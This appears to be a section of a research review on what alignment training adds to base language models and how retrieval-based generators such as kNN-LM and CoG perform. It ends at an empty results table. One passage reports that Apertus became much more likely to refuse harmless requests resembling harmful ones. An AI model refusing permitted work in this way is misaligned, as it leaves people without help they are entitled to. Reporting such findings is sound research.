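A base model that fails a test may lack the ability, or may not have recognised the prompt as a question. Sanh and colleagues showed how much wording can matter by giving GPT-3 one entailment dataset with ten different prompts. Accuracy was 58.8% with the prompt from GPT-3's original paper, but the median for the other nine was 53%, about what guessing would achieve. Aligned models are also sensitive to wording, and instructions can lower their scores. T0 scored 33.7% on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, when the prompts included instructions, and 57.9% without them.

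Ettinger and colleagues found a more extreme case while preparing Olmo 3's base model. They added chat data to a late stage of pretraining, once with the special tokens that mark turns and once with ordinary text in their place. The model scored 46.0 on GSM8K with ordinary text and zero with the special tokens. The zero is almost no evidence about the model's arithmetic, because it arose mainly from the model writing the special tokens into its answers, which the scoring program then couldn't read.

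The choice of prompts and test settings can favour either the base model or the aligned one. T0's base model had to answer prompts written as instructions, which puts a base model at a disadvantage. Wei and colleagues instead tested FLAN's base model with the prompts that OpenAI had designed for GPT-3, but FLAN's own prompts for classification tasks also listed the possible answers. Xu and colleagues warn that tests can also be biased against aligned models, because the default settings of common testing software suit base models and tight length limits cut off the answers of models that reason at length.

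An experiment by Wei and colleagues nearly removes the problem. It uses *prompt tuning*, which trains a few artificial vectors placed in front of the input and leaves the model's weights unchanged, so each model gets a prompt fitted to it. The researchers did this for both FLAN and its base model, again holding out related tasks from the instruction tuning. FLAN did better in every comparison, often by more than 10% with only 32 training examples. So format explains a good part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

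For current models, the published figures rarely allow a direct comparison between a base model and its aligned version. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, for example, gives the base model an average of 76.7 and the final reasoning model 73.2, but the two averages come from different benchmarks, so the lower figure doesn't show that alignment made the model worse. Base models have also changed, because their training can now include alignment data. Adding instructions and worked reasoning to Olmo 3's midtraining raised the base model's average from 48.8 to 50.7 in one test, and its mathematics score from 43.1 to 48.7. Some of the benefit of alignment data therefore now appears in the base model's score, which makes the later stages look less important than they would have in 2021.

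### What alignment makes worse

Some tasks require a model to be unpredictable. In rock-paper-scissors, the only safe strategy against a good opponent is to choose among the three moves at random, with equal probability. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) found that base models consistently did better than aligned models at such games, at generating random numbers and at original creative writing. The aligned models favoured the number 7, became almost completely predictable in some game positions, and tended to produce pleasant but less original writing. Models with better scores on common benchmarks tended to do worse on these tasks.

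The solution to the reinforcement learning objective shows how this can happen. Suppose a base model gives each of the ten digits a 10% chance, and raters find 7 slightly more convincing as a random choice, so its reward is 0.2 points higher. With β = 0.1, the best possible model under that objective makes 7 about 7.4 times as likely as any other digit, raising its probability to 45%. Each response is acceptable on its own, so a reward that scores one response at a time can't detect that 7 appears too often.

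A model can lose variety without solving fewer problems. After DPO, the reasoning version of Olmo 3 spread its probability over fewer options than before. Yet when Ettinger and colleagues gave it up to 32 attempts at each AIME problem, it solved more problems at least once than the instruction-tuned version did. This only partly answers West and Potts, because a competition problem has one correct answer, so a model can abandon many wrong approaches and still solve it, while a story has no correct answer.

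Alignment can also damage *calibration*, the match between a model's probabilities and how often it is right. Pretraining encourages good calibration because its loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true frequencies. With a reward for correct answers, if one answer is right 70% of the time and the only alternative 30%, expected reward is highest when the model always gives the first. Even with a KL penalty at β = 0.1, a model that starts out at 70% and 30% would end up giving the first answer 99% of the time. In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice exam questions matched its accuracy closely before alignment and much less closely afterwards. Rewarding a model for declining to answer, as the K2-Horizon team did, addresses part of the problem by teaching the model when not to answer, but it doesn't teach the model to give accurate probabilities.

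Losses on particular benchmarks are also common, often between one alignment stage and the next. Reinforcement learning raised Olmo 3.1 Instruct's mathematics scores, but its AlpacaEval score dropped from 69.7 to 59.8. Apertus became much more likely to refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. A wider mix of training tasks can prevent some of these losses. When Ettinger and colleagues used reinforcement learning only on exact constraints, IFEval scores rose but chat quality fell. With a mixture of tasks, IFEval scores improved about as much and chat quality held up.

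### Which uses require alignment

The evidence supports the view that a model needs alignment before people can use it through ordinary requests. An aligned model usually responds much better than a base model to a question typed without examples, and this advantage extends, unevenly, to requests unlike those in the training data. Alignment matters less for people who can write prompts with examples. A base model may be better for sampling varied text or for choosing among fixed answers by their probability.

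Researchers can meaningfully test how well an unaligned retrieval-based generator continues a passage or ranks ready-made answers, as Cao and colleagues did with their phrase-retrieval model. But a poor response from such a model to a plain request would provide little evidence about retrieval, since an ordinary base model might have responded just as badly.

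## Is the training necessary, or does the base model already have the abilities?

Instruction tuning uses far less text than pretraining but changes a model's behaviour a great deal. One explanation is that the base model could already do most of what users ask and needed only a small adjustment to start answering. Researchers have tested this by looking for the smallest change that turns a base model into a usable assistant. That change can be tiny for ordinary chat, but the evidence is more mixed for mathematics and other tasks with a right answer.

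### A thousand examples

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed the best-known version of this explanation, the *superficial alignment hypothesis*. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". The web contains advertisements, arguments, lists of questions and patient explanations, and on this view alignment mainly makes the model write like the explanations. A small set of examples should then be enough to align the model.

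To test whether a base model already has the abilities it needs to follow instructions, Zhou and colleagues tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 examples, with no preference training. They took 750 examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short stories, wrote 200 themselves and adapted 50 from an existing collection of tasks. The requests varied widely, but the responses all had the style of a helpful assistant.

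Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with others on 300 new prompts. They judged its response equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Google's Bard's in 58%, and that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback, in 65%. A more telling comparison is with a copy of the same base model tuned on 52,000 examples, which LIMA generally beat. Zhou and colleagues also read 20 of LIMA's responses to requests unlike any in its training data and found that 16 met the request.

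LIMA was less reliable at refusing harmful requests. Its training data included only 13 examples of such refusals, and it responded safely to six of ten malicious test prompts.

### Prompts, responses without requests, and poems

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, examined how alignment changes a model's choice of individual tokens. They had an aligned Llama 2 model answer 1,000 requests, then checked how the base model ranked each token in the answers. The base model ranked the same token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%. The tokens it ranked lower were often stylistic words, such as "However" and "Thank", or the beginnings of refusals.

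This probably overstates the similarity. The base model was given the aligned model's answer up to each position, so it never had to start an answer itself, and the two models differed most in the first few tokens. A small share of tokens can also matter a lot. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, compare this to a weak chess engine that agrees with a strong one on 95% of moves but could still find the other 5% very hard to work out.

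Lin and colleagues' second experiment avoids the first problem, because the base model has to write the whole answer. Their method, URIAL, leaves the weights alone and puts a fixed prompt of 1,011 tokens before each request. The prompt describes a helpful assistant and gives three examples of its answers. OpenAI's models graded the responses from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including helpfulness, accuracy and safety, with these average scores:

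| Base model | Simple template | URIAL | Developer's aligned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | – | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

With two of the three base models, a page or two of text did slightly better than the developer's alignment. In one case the tuning seems to have done harm, as Mistral's aligned model answered that Facebook had not changed its name, while the base model with URIAL gave the new name. The style of the examples mattered a lot. Llama 2 7B scored only 3.18 with plainly written examples and no description of the assistant, and examples retrieved for each request also did worse than URIAL. The effect of style fits the hypothesis, but it would also appear if the graders simply liked the style. Lin and colleagues say that coding, mathematics and interactive agents may still need tuning.

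A URIAL prompt still shows the model which response goes with which request. Hewitt and colleagues removed this information in *response tuning*, where they trained models on LIMA's responses with every request replaced by an empty string. A judge model compared these models' responses with those of models given ordinary instruction tuning on the same data, where a 50% win rate would mean equal quality. Response-tuned Llama 2 7B won 43.3% of the comparisons, against 2.4% for the base model.

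The connection between requests and responses must therefore have come largely from pretraining. In a direct test, base Llama 2 gave a request's own response a higher probability than the response to some other request 80.4% of the time, compared with 77.4% for the instruction-tuned version. A base model can already match answers to requests, but it gives more probability to text that isn't an answer.

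*Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (An, Kim and Kim, 2024) repeated the experiment with four newer base models. Human raters found 90% of the response-tuned Gemma 2 9B's answers acceptable, and 84% of the 2B version's. When An and colleagues added refusals to the training responses, the models learned to decline unsafe requests without having seen such requests in training. However, the refusals explained which policy the request had broken, so they gave the models some information about the unseen requests.

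Hewitt and colleagues went further and tuned models on a single narrow task. The table gives these models' win rates against a model tuned on LIMA's full data. OLMo is a useful check because its developers did not deliberately put instruction data into its pretraining.

| Tuning data | Llama 2 7B | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| LIMA's responses only | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| Mathematics word problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
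| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

A model tuned only on poems will answer a question about the names of US states in prose. The exception was models tuned on chess games, which answered almost everything with a chess game. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this is because nearly all games open with one of a few moves, which makes the opening very easy to learn.

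Hewitt and colleagues also got a base model to follow instructions without any training. They multiplied its next-token probabilities by those of a hand-written program with three rules: make the end of the response gradually more likely, penalise repeated tokens, and raise or lower the probability of 15 particular tokens. The combination won 24.4% of comparisons against the instruction-tuned model. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the rules closed about 70% of the gap between the base model and the instruction-tuned one, although they contain no information about any task. The answers were coherent but often poor. Hewitt and colleagues print three of them and consider only one really good.

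Gains on older benchmarks may also reflect little new ability. In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, Kung and Peng (2023) tuned Google's T5 model on a small amount of instruction data and tested it on unfamiliar classification tasks. Its accuracy rose from 30% to 43%, but a random baseline scored 42.6%, so the model may have learned little more than what an answer should look like.

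### Tasks that keep improving with more data

Nearly all the support for the hypothesis comes from chat, where a person or a model decides which response is better. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. On new problems, the LIMA copy got 14.7% right and the mathematics copy 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their responses using the judging prompt from the LIMA study, it preferred the LIMA copy 84.4% of the time and the mathematics copy 0.24% of the time. Such preferences are therefore a poor measure of ability, which also weakens the results from URIAL and response tuning.

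Raghavendra and colleagues also tuned models from three families on increasing numbers of examples, up to 10,000. Accuracy *P* rose with the number of examples *D* roughly as a power law:

$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

The constant *b* depends on the model and the task. On such a curve, every doubling of the data multiplies accuracy by the same factor, so no small set of examples is enough. (The curve can't continue forever, since accuracy can't exceed 100%.) An analysis of the models' mistakes suggests that more data kept helping because reasoning errors continued to fall after format errors had stopped falling at about 100 examples.

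This is strong evidence against the prediction that a few examples are enough. It is weaker evidence against the claim that the abilities come from pretraining, because an ability that is already there might take thousands of examples to bring out reliably. Raghavendra and colleagues also found that the curves for different base models did not cross, so the models that started out better stayed better.

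Nathan Lambert, who worked on alignment at the Allen Institute for AI, takes roughly this position in Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*. He calls the superficial alignment hypothesis wrong because the gains from post-training go far beyond style. The institute raised the average score of its OLMoE model from 35 to 48 by improving post-training while leaving most of the pretraining unchanged. But Lambert also thinks that post-training mostly draws out behaviour latent in the base model, and that teaching a model entirely new skills is much less efficient. His disagreement with Zhou and colleagues is therefore mainly about the word "superficial".

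Measurements inside the network are also inconclusive. In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found that the hidden vectors of a base model and its tuned version stay nearly identical until the last layers, which looks like a superficial change. However, tuning only the middle layers of a 7-billion-weight model produced mathematics scores up to ten points higher than tuning all the layers.

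### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

Since 2025 the argument has centred on reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, the stage that brought Olmo 3 its largest gains in mathematics. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether it lets a model solve problems that its base model can't. They measured *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. For a problem that a model solves with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance of at least one success is

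$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 47% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts, and a 92% chance in 256. Suppose a base model has a 10% chance per attempt on each of two problems, and training raises the chance on one to 90% but lowers it on the other to zero. The average pass@1 rises from 10% to 45%, while the average pass@64 falls from almost 100% to 50%.

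Yue and colleagues found that trained models did better with one attempt, but base models overtook them after tens or hundreds. This held in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, with models of up to 32 billion weights. On one mathematics benchmark, the largest base model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses can't explain much of this, since 24 of the 25 hardest GSM8K problems that a base model solved had at least one correct answer with valid reasoning. By contrast, training on worked solutions from a stronger model also raised the number of solvable problems.

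Later experiments also suggest that the base model already has many of the abilities. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on Alibaba's Qwen3-14B raised pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 GSM8K problems that a smaller Qwen model answered incorrectly before the training and correctly afterward. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. But the same study found that longer training added a modest gain in reasoning, on top of a much larger gain from better formatting.

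Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) give the best evidence that reinforcement learning can add ability, in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. They pretrained small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems, so they knew exactly what the pretraining data contained. These problems had two to ten steps, and reinforcement learning did not improve pass@128 on problems of that length. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 steps, which the base model could only sometimes solve, improved pass@128 on those problems and on problems with up to 20 steps, which the base model had almost always failed. The gains reached 42%. For problems set in a different context, reinforcement learning worked only if at least about 1% of the pretraining data came from that context.

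The model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail, which helps explain these limits. If it solves a problem 1% of the time, about 8% of groups of eight attempts will contain at least one success. If it solves the problem once in a million attempts, almost no group will. Reinforcement learning can therefore extend an ability step by step from problems the model occasionally solves, but it has trouble building one the model almost entirely lacks.

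Other results fit this account. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning taught a model to chain three to five calculations if it had already seen examples that chained two. Without such examples, the model made no progress, even though it could do each calculation separately. *OMEGA* (2025) found that training on separate mathematical skills seldom taught models to combine them, and that accuracy stayed near zero on most problems requiring a new strategy. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) did raise pass@256 by adding a teacher's guidance on problems near or beyond the model's limit. That guidance could have supplied what the base model lacked, much as the worked solutions did in Yue and colleagues' experiment.

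Models that search for information may have more to gain from training. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a model to answer questions in which the second search depends on the result of the first. With 64 attempts, it solved 81 of 100 problems, compared with 77 before training. Most of the improvement came from how it used the retrieved text, and less from its choice of searches. They conclude that the training taught new capabilities, but the evidence is weak. The trained model solved five problems it had failed before and failed one it had solved, which could easily be chance, and it was already an aligned model before this training.

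Whether the base model already has an ability also depends on how many attempts one counts. An ordinary language model gives every possible response some probability, so even a very bad one would solve every problem with enough attempts, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge. If training makes a one-in-a-billion solution routine, it has only changed a probability, but for practical purposes the model can do something new. Yue and colleagues also leave open whether a model trained for much longer would eventually overtake the base model.

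### Measuring what alignment adds

Words like "knowledge" and "capabilities" leave both sides a lot of room. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace them with a quantity in bits. For them, a task *T* consists of a distribution of inputs and a rule for scoring the outputs. Its *complexity* at a score δ is the length of the shortest program that reaches that score on average:

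$$C(T_\delta) = \min_{P}\,\{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P) \ge \delta\}$$

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\,\{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

In the second line, the program can also use a model's weights θ, which don't count towards its length. To reach 90% accuracy on school mathematics without a model, the program would have to contain everything needed to understand the questions and work out the answers, and would presumably be very long. With a good model, it might need only a prompt. The superficial alignment hypothesis then becomes the claim that, for many tasks of practical interest, the required program is long without the model and short with it.

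No procedure can find the shortest program in general, but any program that works sets an upper limit on the shortest length. Vergara-Browne and colleagues built their programs from the methods that earlier studies had used as evidence. Some contain a prompt, others contain training examples and the code to tune the model on them, and others contain a small set of extra weights. The researchers compressed the text with the model itself. A token the model gives a probability of one quarter takes two bits, and a token it is nearly certain of takes almost none.

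Some of the resulting programs are very short. Without adaptation, none of the three base models scored above 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, raised the score of the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 to 72.2%. A 151-kilobyte program raised it to 78.4%.

These two figures also largely reconcile the findings of Zhou and colleagues with those of Raghavendra and colleagues. Most of the improvement took a program of a few hundred bytes, and the next six points took one about 275 times as long. Alignment therefore looks superficial when judged by the first step alone, although more data keeps raising the score.

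Vergara-Browne and colleagues then compared models before and after alignment. The pretrained Olmo 3, with 7 billion weights, could reach 67.6% on GSM8K, but this took a program of about 5 million bits, or 625 kilobytes. Its best score on IFEval, the test of exact constraints, took about 3 megabytes. SmolLM3, with 3 billion weights, needed 6.2 gigabytes to reach its best GSM8K score. For the aligned versions, programs longer than about 10,000 bits, or just over a kilobyte, made hardly any difference, because alignment had already put most of the necessary information into the weights.

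The largest of these numbers, 6.2 gigabytes, is roughly the size of SmolLM3 itself at 16 bits per weight, so the program was most likely a complete retrained copy of the model. A much shorter program may exist that nobody has found. The alignment data for both models also included training material for GSM8K and IFEval, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues point out that this could explain part of the drop in program length.

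Alignment mainly makes it easier to access abilities that a base model shows only with the right prompt or further tuning. For chat with a strong base model, a good prompt can provide much of the same access, so in that sense the training isn't strictly necessary.

However, alignment may do more than make existing abilities accessible. It raised SmolLM3's best GSM8K score from 58.4% to 82.8%, and no program that the researchers tried got the pretrained model that far. Their method can't determine whether the difference comes from new abilities or from existing ones that their programs failed to reach. A short program also doesn't mean that alignment is easy, because the measure counts only the finished program and not the work of finding it.

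Given these results, the first thing to check in a retrieval-based generator is its pretraining. If its network never learned which responses fit which requests, tuning on a thousand examples is unlikely to be enough. Hewitt and colleagues' ranking test could detect this before tuning, if the generator can assign a probability to a whole response.

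## How do models that retrieve their output work, and how well do they write?

Retrieval-based generators are still small research models. Those that copy phrases mostly build on the version of GPT-2 with about 124 million weights, a base model that OpenAI released in 2019. An ordinary model of that size would make a poor assistant, so it is more useful to compare these generators with the same model without a datastore. Retrieval raises some scores a lot, but readers have not always noticed a difference in the text.

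### Looking up what came next

A language model turns the text so far into a vector and then predicts the next token from that vector. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, suspected that the first step is easier. Most English speakers know that "Dickens wrote" and "Dickens is the author of" can be followed by the same words, even if they can't name a Dickens novel. If a model gives two such contexts similar vectors, a system can continue one by looking up what followed the other.

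This is how the nearest-neighbour language model, or kNN-LM, works. Its datastore pairs the vector $f(c_i)$ of each context $c_i$ in a corpus with the token $w_i$ that came next. To continue a new context *x*, the system finds the set *N* of stored vectors nearest to *f(x)*. There were 1,024 of them in the main experiments. It then turns their distances into probabilities:

$$P_{k\text{NN}}(y \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{i \in N} \mathbb{1}[w_i = y]\; e^{-d(f(c_i),\, f(x))}}{\sum_{i \in N} e^{-d(f(c_i),\, f(x))}}$$

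Here *d* is the squared distance between two vectors, and $\mathbb{1}[w_i = y]$ is 1 if the neighbour's next token was *y* and 0 otherwise. Suppose the text so far is "The capital city of Ontario is" and the search returns three neighbours. "Toronto" followed two of them, at distances 1 and 2, and "Ottawa" followed the third, at distance 2. The exponentials are 0.37, 0.14 and 0.14, so "Toronto" gets a probability of 0.79 and "Ottawa" gets 0.21. Every other token gets zero, which is one reason to mix this distribution with the language model's own, using the weight λ.

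The usual score for such a model is *perplexity*, which is computed from the probabilities that the model gives to the actual tokens of a test text:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log P(w_t \mid w_{<t})\Big)$$

A perplexity of 16 means the model is about as uncertain as if it had to choose among 16 equally likely tokens. On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with 103 million tokens, adding the datastore lowered the perplexity of a 247-million-weight model from 18.65 to 16.12 without further training. The best λ was 0.25.

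This datastore held only the model's own training text, so it contained nothing new. In *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?*, Xu, Alon and Neubig (2023) got 55% of the gain without any retrieval, by combining the outputs of two parts of the network's last layer. They also found that an approximate search worked better than an exact one. So on familiar text, a good part of the improvement doesn't come from recalling particular passages.

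New text in the datastore helped more. Khandelwal and colleagues trained a model on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia and gave it a datastore of about 3 billion. Its perplexity fell from 19.59 to 13.73, lower than the 15.17 of a model trained on all 3 billion tokens. A datastore of books lowered the perplexity of a model trained on Wikipedia from 34.84 to 20.47 on books, although a model trained on books reached 11.89. The best λ for this unfamiliar text was 0.65, so most of the probability came from the datastore.

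### Better predictions without better text

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that people wrote. In *kNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2023) had GPT-2 continue passages from WikiText-103 with and without retrieval from a datastore. Retrieval improved its perplexity from 14.8 to 12.6, but the text it generated was no better.

One measure, MAUVE, scores how closely a large set of machine-written texts resembles a set of human-written ones, with a maximum of 100. Retrieval raised the score from 77.3 to 79.3 with one method of sampling tokens and lowered it from 80.7 to 79.3 with another. Three English teachers and editors also compared 45 pairs of continuations, and chose GPT-2 without retrieval 51% of the time. All three agreed on only 17 pairs, so they could easily have missed a small difference, but probably not a large one.

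The explanation is that perplexity depends on the average loss over all tokens. Retrieval made only 42% of the tokens in the test text more probable. Suppose that λ is 0.25 and the retrieved distribution gives the correct token no probability. Mixing multiplies the language model's probability for that token by 0.75, which adds 0.29 to the loss. Now suppose that the correct token is part of an obscure name, and that the language model gives it a probability of 0.01 and the retrieved distribution 0.9. The mixture gives it 0.23, and the loss falls by 3.1. In the average, that one decrease outweighs ten increases of 0.29, but when the model generates text, each of those ten positions is another chance to pick a worse word.

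As the generated text grew longer, the retrieved distribution also became less certain relative to the language model's. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model's writing becomes less like the human-written contexts in the datastore, so the search finds poorer matches.

Larger base models don't remove these problems. Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024), in *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, added datastores to three models with 7 or 8 billion weights and tested them on 22 datasets. One datastore held 610 million tokens from Wikipedia, news and reviews, and the other 200 million from mathematics textbooks. Retrieval usually helped a little on tasks such as deciding whether a review is positive, but it lowered scores on most of the reasoning tests. Llama 2 7B's score on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, fell from 14.8 to 12.1 with the general datastore and to 13.5 with the mathematics one.

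Geng and colleagues conclude that kNN-LMs are good at memory and poor at reasoning, but even the claim about memory seems generous. They count Natural Questions as a reasoning task, though its questions often call for a single fact from Wikipedia, and adding a datastore with Wikipedia text changed every model's score on it by less than one point. When asked for the largest supermarket chain in the UK, one model answered "Tesco" without retrieval and "Asda" with it. The answer changed because the search had found a news story in which "Asda" followed the words "supermarket giant", a similar context that didn't answer the question.

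Better retrieval would solve only part of this. When Geng and colleagues put the test questions and their answers into the datastore, so that the correct answer was always among the neighbours, Llama 3 8B's score on Natural Questions rose from 23.6 to only 46.4. They also searched for the best λ for OpenbookQA, a multiple-choice test of elementary science, and for HotpotQA, whose questions often need facts from two articles. Both values were close to zero, which means almost ignoring the datastore. Their resources limited them to datastores of at most 610 million tokens, and a much larger one might do better.

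### Learning when to copy

A constant λ gives the datastore the same influence at every token, whether or not the search has found anything useful. A later system called NEST varies the weight, while memory models replace the search with a trained network. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, have the network learn the weight during pretraining. Their models copy single tokens from earlier in the same context, so there is no external datastore, but the mixture has a familiar form:

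$$P(y \mid x) = (1-\lambda_t)\,P_{\text{LM}}(y \mid x) + \lambda_t\,P_{\text{copy}}(y \mid x), \qquad \lambda_t = c_t\,(1-s_t)$$

At each step *t*, the output layer produces a probability $c_t$ that the next token should be copied. The copying part then produces a probability $s_t$ that the context contains nothing suitable, in which case the token comes from the ordinary distribution. The model learns from the usual next-token loss when to copy, without labels.

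With 1.7 billion weights, these models scored 0.4 to 0.9 points higher on average than ordinary ones on seven standard benchmarks. The advantage persisted after instruction tuning on the same data. The tuned version with full attention scored 43.0 on IFEval, which tests exact constraints, against 41.2 for the ordinary model, and 33.1 against 28.9 on GSM8K. This is encouraging for retrieval-based generators because it shows that instruction tuning can work on a model that copies some of its output tokens.

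In another experiment, closer to using an external datastore, Godey and Artzi fine-tuned the models on HotpotQA with the documents hidden from the main network, so that only the copying part could access them. With five irrelevant paragraphs among the documents, the models kept 90% to 97% of the accuracy they had when nothing was hidden. Geng and colleagues got no benefit from retrieval on the same kind of question. Training the network to use what it copies may account for much of the difference, although Godey and Artzi's models also had far fewer documents to search.

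### Copying phrases from retrieved documents

A copied token can be the start of a name that the model then gets wrong. Lan, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Is All You Need*, proposed copying whole phrases instead, with a model called the Copy-Generator, or CoG. Its *prefix encoder*, a GPT-2 network, turns the text so far into a vector *q*. Its *phrase encoder*, based on Google's BERT, reads a document in both directions and produces two half-length vectors for each token, one for use when the token starts a phrase and one for when it ends a phrase. The vector for a phrase that runs from token *s* to token *e* joins two of these halves:

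$$p = [\,\text{start}(s)\,;\ \text{end}(e)\,], \qquad P(\text{phrase} \mid \text{text so far}) \propto \exp(q \cdot p)$$

This saves a great deal of storage. A 256-token document contains 32,896 possible phrases, but the system represents them all with only 512 half-vectors.

Even so, a large collection has too many phrases to compare at every step. CoG therefore first retrieves 1,024 documents on the same topic as the prefix and considers only their phrases, about 950,000 on average. It can also choose ordinary tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary. In one example, the model copied the name of a television series in a single step and took the punctuation around a film title from the vocabulary.

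To prepare the training data, a program cuts each document into phrases from left to right. It always takes the longest run of tokens that also occurs in another document, and takes a single token if it finds no match. If a document splits into *n* pieces, the loss for choosing them is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{phrase}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \big(\log Z_k - q_k \cdot p_k\big), \qquad Z_k = \sum_{p \in \mathcal{P}_k} e^{\,q_k \cdot p} + \sum_{w \in V} e^{\,q_k \cdot v_w}$$

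Here $q_k$ is the vector for the text before piece *k*, and $p_k$ is the vector for the piece itself. The set $\mathcal{P}_k$ contains the phrases in the piece's source document, and $v_w$ is the fixed vector of token *w* in the vocabulary *V*. Researchers call this a *contrastive* loss because it falls when the correct phrase scores higher than the wrong ones. It resembles the ordinary next-token loss, except that the wrong phrases are only a sample of those in the collection. Lan and colleagues also add the next-token loss so that the model can still write token by token.

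Lan and colleagues tested CoG on WikiText-103, giving it 32 tokens of an article and having it write the next 128. It scored 26.14 on MAUVE, against 23.43 for a GPT-2 model tuned on the same text. In 100 comparisons, human judges preferred CoG 48% of the time and GPT-2 28% of the time. However, CoG's two encoders have 248 million weights, twice as many as GPT-2, and the researchers did not test an ordinary model of that size. Much of the copying was also very short, with single words making up 58% of selections when the model always took the highest-scoring candidate.

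Liu, Ji and colleagues (2024) later found a smaller benefit when they ran CoG as a baseline for their own phrase model in *Generation with Dynamic Vocabulary*. When the models chose the highest-scoring candidate at every step, Lan and colleagues had reported a MAUVE of 26.01 for CoG and 19.87 for GPT-2, whereas Liu and colleagues got 21.61 and 20.47. On legal text, CoG scored 19.46 in their tests, below the 22.97 of a GPT-2 model with no legal training. Their own model reached 25.69 on WikiText-103, so copying phrases can still help, but the size of the gain depends heavily on the implementation.

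### Searching all the phrases at once

CoG can copy only from the documents that its first search returns. Cao and colleagues' phrase-retrieval generator skips this document search and directly searches its whole index of 137 million phrases, taken from 29 million blocks of Wikipedia text. Training updates only the prefix encoder, which is again GPT-2. Training the phrase encoder too would require recomputing the whole index after each update.

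It is hard to decide what the model should learn to retrieve, because a sentence can be split in many ways and the same phrase may occur in thousands of articles. Cao and colleagues began by running a parser over the text and keeping only phrases of two to ten words that form a grammatical unit, leaving out very common and very rare ones. Each occurrence of a phrase needs its own entry in the index, so by their count, removing the most frequent 1% of phrases would halve its size. When a phrase occurred in several places, they chose the copy whose surroundings best matched the training text.

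The model then revises these targets. For each prefix in the training text, it retrieves its 128 best candidates. If any match the words that come next in the text, the highest-scoring match becomes the new target. For the prefix "Go right for the top when you", the first target might be "want". If the model also retrieves "want to make things happen", which is how the sentence continues, and scores it higher, that phrase replaces "want". The researchers call this *self-reinforcement*, although the method uses no reward model and never trains on text the model generated.

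Since the model can produce the same text in several ways, its probability for a text is a sum over all the ways of dividing it:

$$P(x_1 \ldots x_n) = \sum_{\text{segmentations}}\ \prod_{j}\, P(\text{piece}_j \mid \text{text before it})$$

Suppose that after "The capital city of Ontario is" the model gives the phrase "the city of Toronto" a probability of 0.05 as a single unit. It could also write the four words separately, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.6, which multiply to about 0.032. If these are the only two ways to produce the phrase, its total probability is about 0.082.

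A text of 20 tokens has 524,288 possible segmentations, but the system doesn't need to list them. It can build up the total from left to right:

$$\alpha_0 = 1, \qquad \alpha_j = \sum_{i=0}^{j-1} \alpha_i\; P(x_{i+1} \ldots x_j \mid x_1 \ldots x_i)$$

Here $\alpha_j$ is the probability of producing the first *j* tokens in any way, so $\alpha_n$ is the probability of the whole text. For 20 tokens this takes at most 210 terms. The shortcut works because the prefix encoder receives the text as ordinary tokens, however the model produced it. Liu and colleagues' model feeds each copied phrase back in as a single unit, so its next prediction depends on the segmentation so far, and the shortcut no longer gives the exact sum. Even in Cao and colleagues' system the result is approximate, because each step considers only the 128 best candidates.

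### Multiple-choice results

Cao and colleagues used this sum to answer multiple-choice questions. They attached each option to the question and took the one with the highest probability as the model's answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | OpenbookQA | TruthfulQA | ARC-Challenge | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
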